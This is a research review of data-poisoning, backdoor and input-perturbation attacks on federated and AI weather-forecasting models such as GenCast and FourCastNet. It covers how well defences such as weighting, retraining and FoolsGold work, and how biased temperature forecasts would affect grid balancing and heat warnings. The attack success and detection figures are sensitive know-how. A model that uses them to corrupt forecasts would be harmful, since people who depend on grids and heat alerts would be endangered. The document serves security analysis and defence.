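Weighting almost cancelled the effect of the learned poisoning. It was much less effective against random noise, which still raised the error by 17% for load and solar and by 23% for net demand. It helped solar forecasts a good deal against the backdoor but did little for net demand and nothing for load.

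A plausible reason is that the backdoor affects only four of the day's 48 half-hours, so the error averaged over the whole day barely changes. The solar backdoor also caused errors at other times, which would have made the attacker's model easier to recognise as bad.

Weighting also needs uncorrupted validation data. The paper refers in one place to a trusted validation set and in another to each client's local validation error. If clients report their own errors, an attacker could report a false one, and an honest client with a corrupted archive could score well on equally corrupted validation data. It would be safer for the coordinator to validate on its own uncorrupted data.

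### Whether retraining beat a fair rival

After retraining, the load forecasts under attack were 11% more accurate than those of a clean federation. The clean model was not retrained, so this result doesn't show that retraining fully reversed the attack's effect. The Czech–Slovak radar study found that personal retraining can improve a shared model even without an attack. A fair comparison would use a clean shared model with the same retraining, which the published tables don't include.

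The experiments also lack a comparison with models that each home trained alone, so it is unclear whether federated training still contributed anything to the retrained model. The load results give some reason to doubt that it did. Before retraining, random noise had raised the error by 20% and learned perturbations by 46%, but afterwards the two models had almost the same error, 0.1023 and 0.1027. Retraining seems to have removed most of the effect of their different starting points.

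When the researchers combined retraining with groups of five and weighting, the load error was 6% lower than with retraining alone, so a better shared model still helped somewhat. For solar, the combination was slightly worse than retraining alone.

Sievers and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that retraining removes the damage from these attacks, but much weaker evidence that it makes a poisoned federation better than a clean one. A weather service's defence would also depend on what its archive contains. Every home in the study had clean readings from 10:30 to 12:30 on every day of its training data, but a weather service might have few examples with which to correct a backdoor that appeared only in a rare type of weather. If the archive itself were corrupted, retraining on it would put the error back into the model.

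### A defence that helped a lone attacker

A rule that compares clients' updates can stop several attackers but fail to stop a single attacker. In *Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Simonov (2024) tested FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble each other. The rule assumes that attackers with a common aim send similar updates, while honest clients' updates differ more because their data differ.

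Ten clients trained linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The two datasets covered house prices and patients' doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Between one and six of the clients were attackers. They raised the target values of records with a chosen combination of features so that the shared model would make predictions that were too high for similar records.

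When only the attackers had such records and there was no defence, the predicted warfarin dose for these patients rose by at least 80% with one attacker and by up to 450% with five. Undefended attacks were weaker when the honest clients also had some of these records, and a lone attacker then had little effect.

This could matter in a weather federation because members may join to learn about weather that their own archives lack. For example, a northern service might rely on a southern member's data for extreme heat. If someone corrupted that data, the northern service's own archive would have few hot days to counter the false examples.

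FoolsGold stopped the attack when there were two or more attackers, but made the damage worse when there was only one. Simonov explains that FoolsGold gave the lone attacker's update the most weight because it was unlike any other participant's.

That result is a problem for a small group of institutions, where one corrupted archive is more likely than several corrupted in the same way. FoolsGold might also favour an honest member with an unusual climate and penalise neighbours with similar weather. But Simonov's models were linear and used no weather data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a forecasting network.

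Attackers can also tailor their updates to the aggregation rule. Zhang and Sikdar (2025), in *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning*, report that such an attack got past robust aggregation and made a shared power-quality model confuse two chosen categories while remaining accurate on the others. The model classifies electrical disturbances rather than forecasting, so the result is better evidence of weaknesses in the aggregation rules than of the risk to forecasts.

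### Altered inputs to a finished weather model

Poisoning changes what a model learns, while an input attack changes the data a trained model receives when it makes a forecast, such as the map of current temperatures. The errors from an input attack stop when the model gets correct data again, but a poisoned model keeps making errors until someone repairs or replaces it. Robust aggregation does not protect against input attacks, because they can succeed even when every client has trained honestly.

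In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that produces a range of possible forecasts. They randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 largest population centres and tried to make GenCast falsely forecast extreme temperatures, wind and rain there. They made their changes to the global weather map two days before the target time.

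The researchers measured the size of the changes against the background error, which is the difference between the short forecast that data assimilation starts from and the corrected map it produces. They allowed the noise to rise by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation.

| Forecast | Rise in noise needed for a false extreme | Detection rate at that level | Average effect at the 0.25% limit |
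|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 3.0% | +24.6 °C |
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 3.1% | +30.7 m/s |
| Rain in 12 hours | less than 0.05% | 0.2% | +221 mm |

The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentages in the experiment refer to noise, not a share of the measurements. It is unclear whether they describe the change itself or the rise in total noise, though the detection results fit the second reading better. On that reading, because the variances of independent errors add, a rise of 0.08% would mean changes with a standard deviation of about 4% of the background error's, which is still small.

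The detection test checked whether the map was noisier than usual. It assumed perfect knowledge of the normal noise, which no forecasting centre has, so a real test of this kind would do worse. Other tests might do better, such as checks for physical inconsistencies between variables, which the researchers mention but did not try.

The low detection rates apply to the smallest changes that produced a false extreme, not to the largest effects in the table. Two older attack methods mostly needed noise above the 0.25% limit to produce one, and the test then detected them at least 95% of the time. An attacker who wanted to add 24.6 °C to a forecast would therefore face a detection risk much higher than 3%.

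Imgrund and colleagues also hid real events. They removed the forecast rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the target region and moved the forecast landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. When they hid the European heatwave of 2006, the model forecast 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which any forecaster would probably question in a summer heatwave. These three selected cases show that hiding an event is possible, but not how often it would work.

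A real attack would be harder than the experiment. The researchers altered the finished global map, while a real attacker would have to alter observations before data assimilation combined them with many others. The researchers argue that control of one weather satellite would be enough, and they estimate its influence from the average share of about 100 satellites. They did not run the altered observations through a real assimilation system. Forecasting centres also issue new forecasts every few hours, so an attacker might have to keep altering observations until somebody acted on a false forecast.

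### Errors of a chosen size

In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to cause a chosen forecast error at a chosen place. One of their targets was a version of FourCastNet, Nvidia's AI weather model, which they adapted to forecast temperature on a coarse global grid for the next three days. They tried to make the forecast 9 to 10 K warmer or colder at one point, with smaller shifts around it. The model's usual error was 1.8 K.

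FABLE changed input temperatures by an average of 0.0087 standard deviations, or about 0.2 K. Some local changes could have been much larger, because the method allowed any single value to move by up to 2.5 standard deviations, or more than 50 K. FABLE missed its target values by almost five times as much as the most accurate rival method, but its inputs stayed closer to the originals.

Deng and colleagues then tested whether three general-purpose anomaly detectors could find the altered inputs. The detectors found 7%, 53% and 95% of them, but only 65% of the third detector's alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered inputs, that detector must also have flagged about half of the clean ones, which would make it impractical for a weather service.

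FABLE was therefore hard to detect reliably. The detector that found 53% of the attacks did somewhat better than chance, since it would have flagged about 30% of clean inputs on the same assumption.

### A doubtful claim of stealth

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, trying to make its next-day forecast look like conditions five days ahead. They succeeded when they changed the temperature field over the whole globe. When they changed only the temperatures over South America, the forecast there shifted but did not match the intended pattern. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information between regions.

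The researchers compared the size of their changes with that of random noise FourCastNet is known to tolerate. The global change was 56.5% as large as that noise, and the regional change was 10.5% as large. They call their changes imperceptible and conclude that carefully chosen changes can do more harm than larger random ones.

This comparison makes the changes look smaller than they were. The random noise covered all 20 of the model's weather variables, while the attack concentrated its changes in one. By the paper's formula, the global attack must have changed the temperature field by about 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 for the noise. Deng and colleagues give a standard deviation of about 21 K for global temperatures, so this would be a typical change of 16 K. For the regional attack, the typical change would be about 12 K within its area.

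If these calculations are right, a comparison with thermometer readings would reveal either attack at once. Arif and colleagues argue that the altered maps would be hard to detect because they are smooth, but they did not run a detection test. Smooth changes may well look natural to the eye, but smoothness is weak evidence that they would survive data assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues make the strongest case of the three papers that an input attack could go unnoticed.

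### Every member has the model

All three groups assumed that the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. With a full copy, an attacker can calculate which small input changes would alter the forecast most and test them in private.

Keeping the parameters secret is an obstacle to an attack, because an attacker without a copy of the model has to learn from the forecasts that the real system issues. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that even 1,000 trials, a low number for such attacks, would take 500 days on a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours. They expect that building an imitation of the model from its published forecasts would also be slow.

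A federation can't keep its model secret from its own members, who receive the current version in every round. Encrypting the connection protects the model in transit but not from the people at either end. An attacker who breaks into the least secure member gets the same copy as one who breaks into the coordinator.

How much this adds to the risk depends on who could otherwise get the model. Imgrund and colleagues and Deng and colleagues both justify their assumption by noting that many leading weather models are already public. A federation that fine-tunes a public model gives away little that an attacker couldn't already get, but one that would otherwise have kept its model on a single institution's computers gives away much more.

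Members may also supply some of the live observations that the forecasts start from. A dishonest member, or an intruder in its systems, could then have both the model and a way to alter its inputs. One regional network usually influences a global map less than a satellite does, but it could matter more to a regional model that depends on a few stations.

Local retraining might make the shared copy less useful to an attacker, because each member would then forecast with a slightly different model, but it is unclear how much this would help. In the KIT experiment, attackers tuned their perturbations to a stand-in model trained on their own data, and the perturbations still harmed the shared model. However, these perturbations were far larger than the ones Imgrund and colleagues used, and the attackers introduced them during training. None of the three weather papers tested an input attack on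 a federated model, with or without local retraining.

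## Effects of wrong temperature forecasts on energy planning

A temperature forecast that is too cold across a whole country can shift expected electricity demand by thousands of megawatts. In France, the 1.9 K bias that Chichifoi and colleagues measured would raise forecast winter demand by about 4,600 MW, roughly three times the reserve that the grid operator contracts for manual use. The 0.22 K bias predicted by averaging theory would raise it by about 530 MW, which is less than the operator's usual forecast error.

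No published study or grid incident appears to involve a poisoned federated model, so this section infers the likely effects from demand statistics, simulations with false temperatures and a severe winter storm.

### From the temperature forecast to the power stations

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and some power stations need hours to start. Suppliers, producers and grid operators therefore plan each day in advance.

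In France, energy planning starts with suppliers, who estimate their customers' demand from past consumption, the time of day and week, and a temperature forecast. Suppliers or producers also forecast wind and solar output, which depends much more on wind and cloud than on temperature, so a pure temperature bias mainly affects the demand forecast. French law makes suppliers and producers responsible for any gap between the power they feed into the grid and the power they take out, as RTE's *L'équilibre offre-demande d'électricité pour l'hiver 2018-2019* (2020) explains. This gives them a financial reason to compare their forecasts with metered consumption.

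RTE, the national grid operator, checks the plan the day before. Producers submit their running schedules at 16:30, according to RTE's *Demande de dérogation relative au délai de mise en œuvre* (2025), a request to the energy regulator. RTE compares expected supply with expected demand and checks whether any power line is likely to be overloaded. If it finds a gap, it can order a slow-starting power station to start hours ahead.

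This check works against a temperature bias only if RTE and the suppliers use different weather forecasts. If both used the same poisoned model, their demand forecasts would have similar errors and so would agree with each other. Neighbouring countries that used the model would make the same mistake, so France might count on imports that its neighbours needed themselves.

Producers and suppliers can correct their plans during the day as newer forecasts and real consumption figures arrive. RTE updates its network studies until 45 minutes before delivery. Cross-border trading closes an hour before delivery, after which RTE has to deal with any remaining imbalance.

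RTE uses automatic reserves first and then a manual reserve, called tertiary. *Délibération de la Commission de régulation de l'énergie du 5 mars 2026* (2026), a decision by the French energy regulator CRE, describes two contracted kinds of tertiary reserve, one available within 13 minutes and the other within 30. RTE can call on them at most four times a day, for four hours in total. These limits suit the sudden failure of a power station better than a forecast that is wrong all day. A reserve that is already covering a forecast error also can't cover a failure. RTE plans to add, in late 2026 or early 2027, a type of reserve with no limit on the number of activations.

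The time for corrections will also get shorter. From 2029, cross-border trading in France will close only 30 minutes before delivery. RTE estimates that this will remove 30% to 40% of the energy it can use for balancing, because many nuclear, thermal and hydroelectric plants need more than 20 minutes' notice. Balancing will then depend more on the companies' own forecasts.

### Why a shared bias adds up

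Suppose a country has n regions, and demand in each changes by s megawatts per degree. If the regional temperature errors are independent, with a standard deviation of σ, they partly cancel. The error in the national average temperature then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the error in the national demand forecast has a standard deviation of sσ√n. If every region has the same bias b, the errors don't cancel, so the national average is wrong by b degrees and the demand forecast by snb megawatts.

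The next table applies this to eight regions, each with a sensitivity of 300 MW per degree. In all three cases, each region's temperature forecast has an RMSE of 1.9 °C.

| Temperature errors in the eight regions | Typical error in national demand (MW) |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1,610 |
| Partly shared (correlation of 0.5) | 3,420 |
| The same bias everywhere | 4,560 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for ordinary errors, because a single weather system can cover several regions. If a cold front arrives half a day later than predicted, the forecast may be too cold in all of them. Ordinary errors therefore cancel out less than the first row suggests, and the extra harm from a shared bias is smaller, though still considerable.

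A constant bias pushes costs in the same direction every day, whereas ordinary errors tend to change sign from one week to the next. But a constant bias is also easier to remove, because a utility that compares forecasts with local thermometers can subtract it. A demand model trained on the biased forecasts would also learn to compensate. The danger is greatest when the bias is new or changes with the weather.

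### The demand error in France

France's electricity demand is unusually sensitive to cold because so many homes have electric heating. RTE estimates that demand rises by up to 2,400 MW for each degree the temperature falls, about as much as the city of Paris consumes.

RTE's other figures support this estimate. For winter 2018–19, it expected a peak of 85,000 MW at normal temperatures and 100,000 MW in a cold spell 6.5 °C below normal, or about 2,300 MW per degree. RTE reports in *Consumption remained stable in 2025 at a lower level than pre-crisis* that the first quarter of 2025 was 1.2 °C colder than that of 2024, which added almost 6 TWh to consumption. Spread over 90 days, that is also about 2,300 MW per degree.

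The following table uses the 2,400 MW figure and assumes that a day-ahead forecast would have the same bias as the three-hour forecasts in the poisoning experiment.

| Temperature bias (K) | Error in winter demand (MW) | Share of the 2025 peak of 88,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 528 | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 4,560 | 5.2% |

In emlyon's *When the climate upends France's electricity model*, Jean-Baptiste Vaujour calculates that RTE's day-ahead demand forecasts miss by 750 MW on average. CRE reports that 500 MW was a third of the tertiary reserve contracted in 2021, so the total was about 1,500 MW. The smaller bias is below both the average error and the reserve, while the larger one is six times the average error and three times the reserve.

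However, the smaller bias would add to the usual errors. If those follow a bell curve, an average absolute error of 750 MW corresponds to a standard deviation of 940 MW, and demand exceeds the forecast by more than 1,500 MW about 6% of the time. A warm bias of 0.22 K would raise this to about 15%, and a warm bias of 1.9 K would raise it to almost 100%. These figures apply to the day-ahead forecast before anyone corrects it.

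A bias of 0.22 K would be much harder to detect in a single city. Crosier found that the best public forecast of the next day's high in seven American cities had an RMSE of 2.7 °F (1.5 °C). Adding a 0.22 °C bias would raise that by only about 1%. A grid operator has a better chance of noticing because regional errors partly cancel in the national total. If the daily errors are independent, RTE would need about two weeks to distinguish a steady 528 MW error from chance. It would notice a steady 4,560 MW error on the first day.

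France would probably have enough power stations to cover even the larger error. RTE's *Perspectives pour le système électrique pour l'hiver 2025-2026* (2025) lists 12,200 MW of gas-fired plants, 1,800 MW of coal and 1,400 MW of oil turbines. Customers who can reduce their consumption on request provide another 3,700 MW. RTE considered a shortage that winter very unlikely, even in a cold spell. A forecast error can still leave plants switched off when people need them. On the coldest days, many plants would already be running, so fewer could be started to cover an error.

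### Errors in one area

A temperature forecast error in one area may overload the local network even if it hardly changes total national demand. Vaujour estimates that each degree of cold adds about 300 MW of demand in the Paris region. If the forecast were 2 °C too warm there and correct everywhere else, demand would exceed the forecast by 600 MW. An error of that size is ordinary at the national level, but the lines into the Paris region would have to carry the extra power, and spare power elsewhere in France would not help if those lines were full.

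RTE looks for such problems in network studies that use the demand forecast. If the forecast is wrong for one region, RTE may not prepare the right remedy, such as switching power to other lines or starting a particular plant to keep the voltage stable.

The damage from a wrong temperature forecast depends heavily on the region. On hot days, each extra degree adds well over 100 MW of demand in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, where air conditioning is common. In Hauts-de-France, in the north, emlyon estimates the effect at about 16 MW per degree, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

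The hot patch in the poisoning experiment was about as large as the Paris region. With five poisoned clients, the forecast inside it was roughly 12 °C too warm. Over Paris in winter, this error could make predicted electricity demand up to 3,600 MW too low. Over thinly populated countryside, it would have very little effect. The Paris figure is an upper limit because predicted demand stops falling once the forecast is warm enough for people to turn off their heating. An error that large over a capital city would also be easy to notice.

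### Too cold or too warm

Whether a bias leads to waste or shortage depends on the season.

| Season | Forecast too cold | Forecast too warm |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, with electric heating | Demand overstated, too many plants running | Demand understated, risk of shortage |
| Summer, with air conditioning | Demand understated, risk of shortage | Demand overstated, too many plants running |

The cold bias in the poisoning experiment would therefore mostly waste money in a French winter but could be dangerous in an American summer. In the Chicago area, Crosier finds that the evening peak rises by 340 to 480 MW for each degree Fahrenheit above 75 °F (24 °C). On a hot day, a forecast that was 1.9 °C too cold would understate the peak by about 1,160 to 1,640 MW, and one that was 0.22 °C too cold would understate it by 135 to 190 MW.

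France is less exposed in summer because fewer homes have air conditioning and hot spells are easier to predict. On heatwave days, RTE's average forecast error falls from 750 to 523 MW, according to emlyon.

If a shortage develops in France, RTE can take several measures before resorting to rotating local power cuts. It can ask the public to save power, which may reduce demand by several hundred megawatts, interrupt supply to large industrial customers that have agreed to this in advance, and lower the voltage on local networks by 5%. In its outlook for 2018–19, RTE expected to need such measures in January or February only if temperatures were 6 °C below normal and unplanned outages removed more than 1,700 MW at the same time. A forecast that was much too warm could make them necessary in less severe conditions, because available plants would have been left switched off.

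Surplus power also causes problems. RTE's outlook for 2025–26 describes periods of low demand and abundant generation as harder to manage than winter peaks. Producers may have to pay to get rid of electricity. UFE (2026), the French electricity industry association, cites 20 March 2026, when the price for reducing output reached −€2,161 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a surplus of 528 MW would cost about €285,000 over 15 minutes. This was an extreme case, and most surplus power costs far less.

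RTE (2025) reports frequent shortfalls in recent years in the automatic reserves that respond to either kind of error. It counted 16 safety events linked to frequency deviations in 2024 and 19 in 2023, compared with about four a year from 2017 to 2022. It also attributes the trend to larger changes in scheduled cross-border flows, but does not mention temperature forecasts as a cause.

### Simulations with false temperatures

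Researchers have tested how deliberately altered temperatures affect forecasts of electricity demand. In an early study, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three kinds of neural network on hourly Swiss demand from January 2015 to May 2017, together with day-ahead weather forecasts for Swiss cities. They then changed the temperatures hour by hour to push the demand forecast as far as possible in one direction.

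The attacker did not know the networks' parameters. In one version, the attacker trained an imitation model on the same historical data and used it to find the most harmful changes. In the other, the attacker fed slightly different temperatures to the real model and observed how its forecasts changed.

When the researchers allowed changes of up to 4 °F (2.2 °C), the average error rose from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. Changes of at most 1 °F (0.6 °C) moved one network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, in a country where demand is usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW.

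The team then used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated power plants with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. When the forecasts were too low, the scheduled plants could not meet demand on 27% or 31% of days in a ten-week test, depending on the attack, and some customers would have lost power. On at least 86% of days, the plants could not increase or reduce their output fast enough. When the forecasts were too high, the main effect was extra cost, which on the worst days apparently reached four to five times the normal hourly cost of $72,000, or about 17% to 21% of a normal day's total.

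These results probably overstate the danger from a poisoned weather model. A shift of 500 MW for 0.6 °C is about 11% of Swiss demand per degree, while real demand in France, which is unusually sensitive to cold, changes by less than 3% per degree. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the networks' exaggerated response to carefully chosen hourly changes. A constant bias would not trigger this response to the same extent.

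The simulated grid was also simpler than a real one. It had a reserve of only 3% of forecast demand and no imports, and its operator could not start more plants after the day-ahead schedule was fixed. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues left out the limits of individual power lines, and including them would have made some shortages worse. The study is good evidence that small temperature errors can make a demand model's predictions wrong, but its rate of power cuts should not be applied to a real country.

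Later work extends the idea to other parts of the power system. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers the hours after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages and need to know how much power each group will use. It concludes that false weather data could compromise the reconnection plan and make the grid unstable. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) cites research in which attacks on forecasts of a grid's inertia, its resistance to sudden changes in frequency, significantly raised operating costs. It also cites a defence, training a demand model on altered examples, that made the model more robust but less accurate.

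All these are input attacks. If an attacker poisoned the federation, the false temperatures would reach the demand model as ordinary-looking weather forecasts. The attacker would have less control over each hour's error, but the error could affect every utility that used the forecast.

### What a better forecast is worth

Estimates of the value of accurate forecasts give a rough idea of what a bias might cost. Crosier estimates that prediction markets are more accurate than the best public forecast by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. On each summer day in the Chicago area, that extra accuracy would avoid more than 100 MW of scheduling error, worth "arguably tens of thousands of dollars".

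The megawatt figure is plausible but slightly high. The markets' advantage averaged about a quarter of a degree over the seven cities, which corresponds to 85 to 125 MW in Chicago. The dollar figure is much less certain, because Crosier does not calculate what the power plants would have cost to run.

On a hot day, a bias of 0.22 °C (0.4 °F) would shift the demand forecast by slightly more than the equivalent of the markets' advantage. If Crosier's valuation is right, this small bias could cost the Chicago area tens of thousands of dollars a day in hot weather. Scaling up this figure would not give the cost of a 1.9 °C bias, because costs rise steeply once cheap plants are fully used.

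### Winter Storm Elliott

PJM, one of the largest grid operators in the United States, badly underestimated demand when Winter Storm Elliott hit the eastern part of the country on 23 December 2022. The temperature in PJM's service area fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in 12 hours, which Fitzpatrick (2023) lists as the steepest fall of its kind in PJM's operating records since 2014.

Early that morning, PJM forecast demand of 119,745 MW for 8 a.m. the next day. A presentation by Sotkiewicz shows that this was 8.6% too low, so actual demand must have been about 131,000 MW. The consultancy ScottMadden puts PJM's error at 8,000 MW, perhaps because it used a later forecast. ScottMadden also reports an error of around 10% at Duke Energy Carolinas.

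The low forecasts left utilities less prepared when generators failed and gas supplies froze. PJM issued two maximum-generation alerts that month and ordered emergency reductions in demand five times (PJM, 2023). According to its report *Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), PJM kept its own system reliable, but some neighbouring systems had power cuts.

It is unclear how much of the demand forecast error came from the temperature forecast. PJM's demand model had little data on such sudden falls in temperature, and the storm came on a holiday weekend, when demand is harder to predict. The event is therefore better evidence of the effects of a large demand error than of how temperature errors cause such errors.

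PJM's underestimate of demand during Winter Storm Elliott also shows the limits of judging forecasts by their average error. S&P Global quotes an expert, Silverstein, who objects to this common practice because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". A backdoor that made forecasts too warm only during severe cold would make those misses bigger on the days when the grid had the least spare capacity. A constant cold bias would have raised PJM's demand forecast during Elliott, bringing it closer to actual demand.

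## Effects on heat and frost warnings and on climate records

Electricity demand changes gradually with temperature, but officials either issue a heat warning or don't. If the true temperature is just above the warning threshold, a forecast that is slightly too cold can stop them from issuing one. On a day 1 K above the threshold, the −1.9 K bias from the experiment on European temperatures would cut the chance that the forecast reaches the threshold from 69% to 33%. The −0.22 K bias that averaging theory predicts would cut it to 65%.

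A forecast that is too warm could cause a frost warning to be missed. Chichifoi and colleagues also suggest that a cold bias could hide climate warming. The attack they tested is unlikely to do this, because it adds a constant error, which shifts a whole temperature series without changing its trend.

### The French heat alert

France created its heat alert system after the heatwave of August 2003, when nearly 15,000 people died, according to *How to use near real-time health indicators to support decision-making*. *Canicules* (2026), a guide from the national public health agency, Santé publique France, describes the current rules. From 1 June to 15 September, Météo-France averages the daily minimum temperatures and, separately, the daily maximums over three consecutive days for each department (an administrative district). If both averages reach the department's thresholds, Météo-France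 normally raises the alert level to orange. In the department around Nice, the thresholds are 31 °C by day and 24 °C by night, according to Ville de Nice's *Plan canicule*.

The thresholds come from a comparison of temperatures and deaths in 14 cities between 1973 and 2003. Above the thresholds, deaths had risen by at least 50% in the largest urban areas and by 100% in other large cities. The thresholds were close to the 99.5th percentile of local temperatures, so the agency used that percentile for the remaining departments. Because they depend on local temperatures, the thresholds are higher in Marseille than in Rennes.

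Forecasters can depart from the thresholds. They consider how confident they are in the forecast and what they know about local weather, as well as humidity, air pollution and large public gatherings. Euronews reports that Météo-France, the health agency and the health ministry discuss the situation every day.

Under Préfecture des Hauts-de-Seine's *Gestion sanitaire des vagues de chaleur* (2024), a plan for a department next to Paris, the prefect responds to an orange heat alert by alerting the mayors and can ask hospitals to activate their emergency plans. Mayors adjust the opening hours of air-conditioned rooms and swimming pools, and can send volunteers to visit frail people who live alone. At the lower yellow level, officials mostly give advice. Yellow also covers forecasts just under the orange thresholds, so a small cold bias would often downgrade an alert to yellow rather than remove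 it.

If a heat alert were missed, hospital data would be a weak substitute. Santé publique France starts its special monitoring of emergency care only when at least one French department is on orange alert. Emergency visits are also a poor guide to deaths. During the heatwaves of 2025, heatstroke, dehydration and low blood sodium accounted for 0.8% of hospital emergency visits in the affected departments, but heat accounted for 12.4% of deaths.

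### The English heat alert

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) issues heat alerts for England together with the Met Office, the national weather service. Until June 2023, a fixed temperature threshold triggered an alert. Officials now use thresholds as an aid to judgement. UKHSA's *Weather-health alerting system*, in its edition of June 2024, gives these figures:

| Expected impact | Rise in deaths | Daytime maximum, London | Daytime maximum, other regions |
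|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 28–31.9 °C | 27–29.9 °C |
| Medium | 20% | 32–39.9 °C | 30–37 °C |
| High | 50% | 40 °C or more | 38 °C or more |

Officials also check whether the night will be among the hottest 5% of summer nights. They then consider how long the heat will last, how many regions it will affect and whether other problems, such as wildfires, will occur at the same time. UKHSA's *What is the difference between Weather-Health Alerts and Severe Weather Warnings?* (2026) also lists existing strain on hospitals as a factor. The colour of the alert (yellow, amber or red) depends on the expected impact and its likelihood. According to UKHSA's *Heat-Health Alerting system*, officials can also issue a yellow alert when more serious effects are possible but they have little confidence in the forecast.

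This gives people more chances to correct a bad forecast than a fixed rule would. However, the Met Office's *Heat-health Alert service* explains that staff assess the likely effects when regional temperature forecasts reach certain thresholds, so a forecast that is too cold may delay or prevent the assessment. Outside London, a bias of −1.9 °C would also move every day with a true maximum between 30 and 31.8 °C from medium to low impact.

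### How a threshold magnifies a small bias

Suppose the true temperature is d degrees above a threshold, and the forecast has a bias b and random errors with a standard deviation σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the forecast reaches the threshold is

P = Φ((d + b) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The next table uses 2.03 K for σ, the RMSE of the untampered model in the European experiment.

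| True temperature | No bias | Bias of −0.22 K | Bias of −1.9 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K below the threshold | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 1 K above | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 3 K above | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

At 3 K above the threshold, the larger bias raises the chance of a miss from 7% to 29%, while the smaller one raises it only to 9%. The cold bias also reduces false alarms (first row), so a service that counted only false alarms would think its forecasts had improved.

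These figures are illustrative. The 2.03 K comes from a small model that forecasts three hours ahead, while officials decide on warnings a day or more ahead using several forecasts. If only one of those forecasts were poisoned, the others would show a different temperature.

A weather service with more accurate forecasts would be more sensitive to the same bias. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) report in *Fatal Errors* that by 2017 the US National Weather Service's forecasts of the next day's average temperature had an RMSE of about 1.08 °C. With that value for σ, the three probabilities at 1 K above the threshold would be 0.82, 0.76 and 0.20.

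Averaging over three days, as in France, has a similar effect. If the errors on different days are independent, they partly cancel and σ falls from 2.03 to 1.17 K, but the bias remains. Suppose the true three-day averages are 1 K above both the day and the night threshold. If day and night errors are also independent, the chance that the forecast reaches both thresholds is 0.65 without a bias, 0.56 with the smaller bias and 0.05 with the larger. If day and night errors are identical, the chances are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.22. Real errors probably fall between these two cases.

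A cold bias has the same effect as raising the threshold, which matters most for thresholds that temperatures rarely reach. Suppose three-day average summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 K, and the threshold is at the 99.5th percentile. If the forecasts had no other errors, a bias of −0.22 K would remove 15% of the days above the threshold, and a bias of −1.9 K would remove 77%. Real summer temperatures do not follow a bell curve exactly.

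Forecasters would probably notice the larger bias, −1.9 K, quickly. With independent daily errors of 2.03 K, they would need about five days of readings from one station to distinguish it from chance, but nearly a year for the −0.22 K bias. So in a long heatwave, the larger bias might delay a warning rather than prevent it. A delay still matters because deaths begin to rise within 24 hours of exposure to heat, according to Santé publique France.

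### What forecast errors do to health

Shrader and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that wrong temperature forecasts cause deaths. They combined records of all deaths in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with the National Weather Service's next-day forecasts. The data had 13.6 million observations, each for one county on one day. They compared days with similar actual temperatures but different forecast errors, allowed for local seasons and national trends, and counted deaths over six days.

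| Forecast average temperature | Extra deaths per 100,000 for each °C too cold | Extra deaths per 100,000 for each °C too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 °C | −0.005 | 0.013 |
| 0–15 °C | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 15–30 °C | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Above 30 °C | 0.073 | 0.002 |

Forecasts that were too mild led to more deaths in both heat and severe cold, while forecasts that were too extreme had no clear effect on deaths. A lasting cold bias would therefore cause deaths in summer without preventing a similar number in winter. Halving the typical forecast error would save an estimated 2,200 lives a year in the United States.

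The hot-day figure is about 3% of an average day's deaths, but it is uncertain, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.13. When the researchers fitted a curve instead of two straight lines, the benefit of more accurate forecasts on hot days was no longer statistically significant. Days with an average temperature above 30 °C, including the night, are also rare in most of Europe.

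For a city of two million people, the central estimate implies about three extra deaths for each very hot day forecast 1.9 °C too cold, and about one for every three such days if the error is 0.22 °C. This indicates the scale of the problem but is not a prediction of an attack's effect. The study's forecasts had almost no average bias (−0.04 °C), so its results reflect errors that changed from day to day. People might learn to allow for a forecast that was always too cold.

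Official heat warnings explain little of the effect. When Shrader and colleagues accounted for whether a warning was in force, their results for hot days hardly changed, so people seem to respond to the ordinary forecast. On very hot days, a forecast 1 °C higher led people to spend 40 minutes less on leisure and more time on work and household tasks, at the same actual temperature. A poisoned forecast could therefore do harm even on days when officials would not have issued a warning.

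### How many deaths warnings prevent

The harm from a missed warning depends on how much good the warning would have done. In *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe*, Urban, Huber and colleagues (2025) studied deaths in 102 places in 14 countries between 1990 and 2019. They compared the risk of death from heat before and after each country introduced a heat prevention plan, adjusting for long-term trends in each region. The plans were associated with 25.2% fewer deaths from extreme heat, or 1.8 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people.

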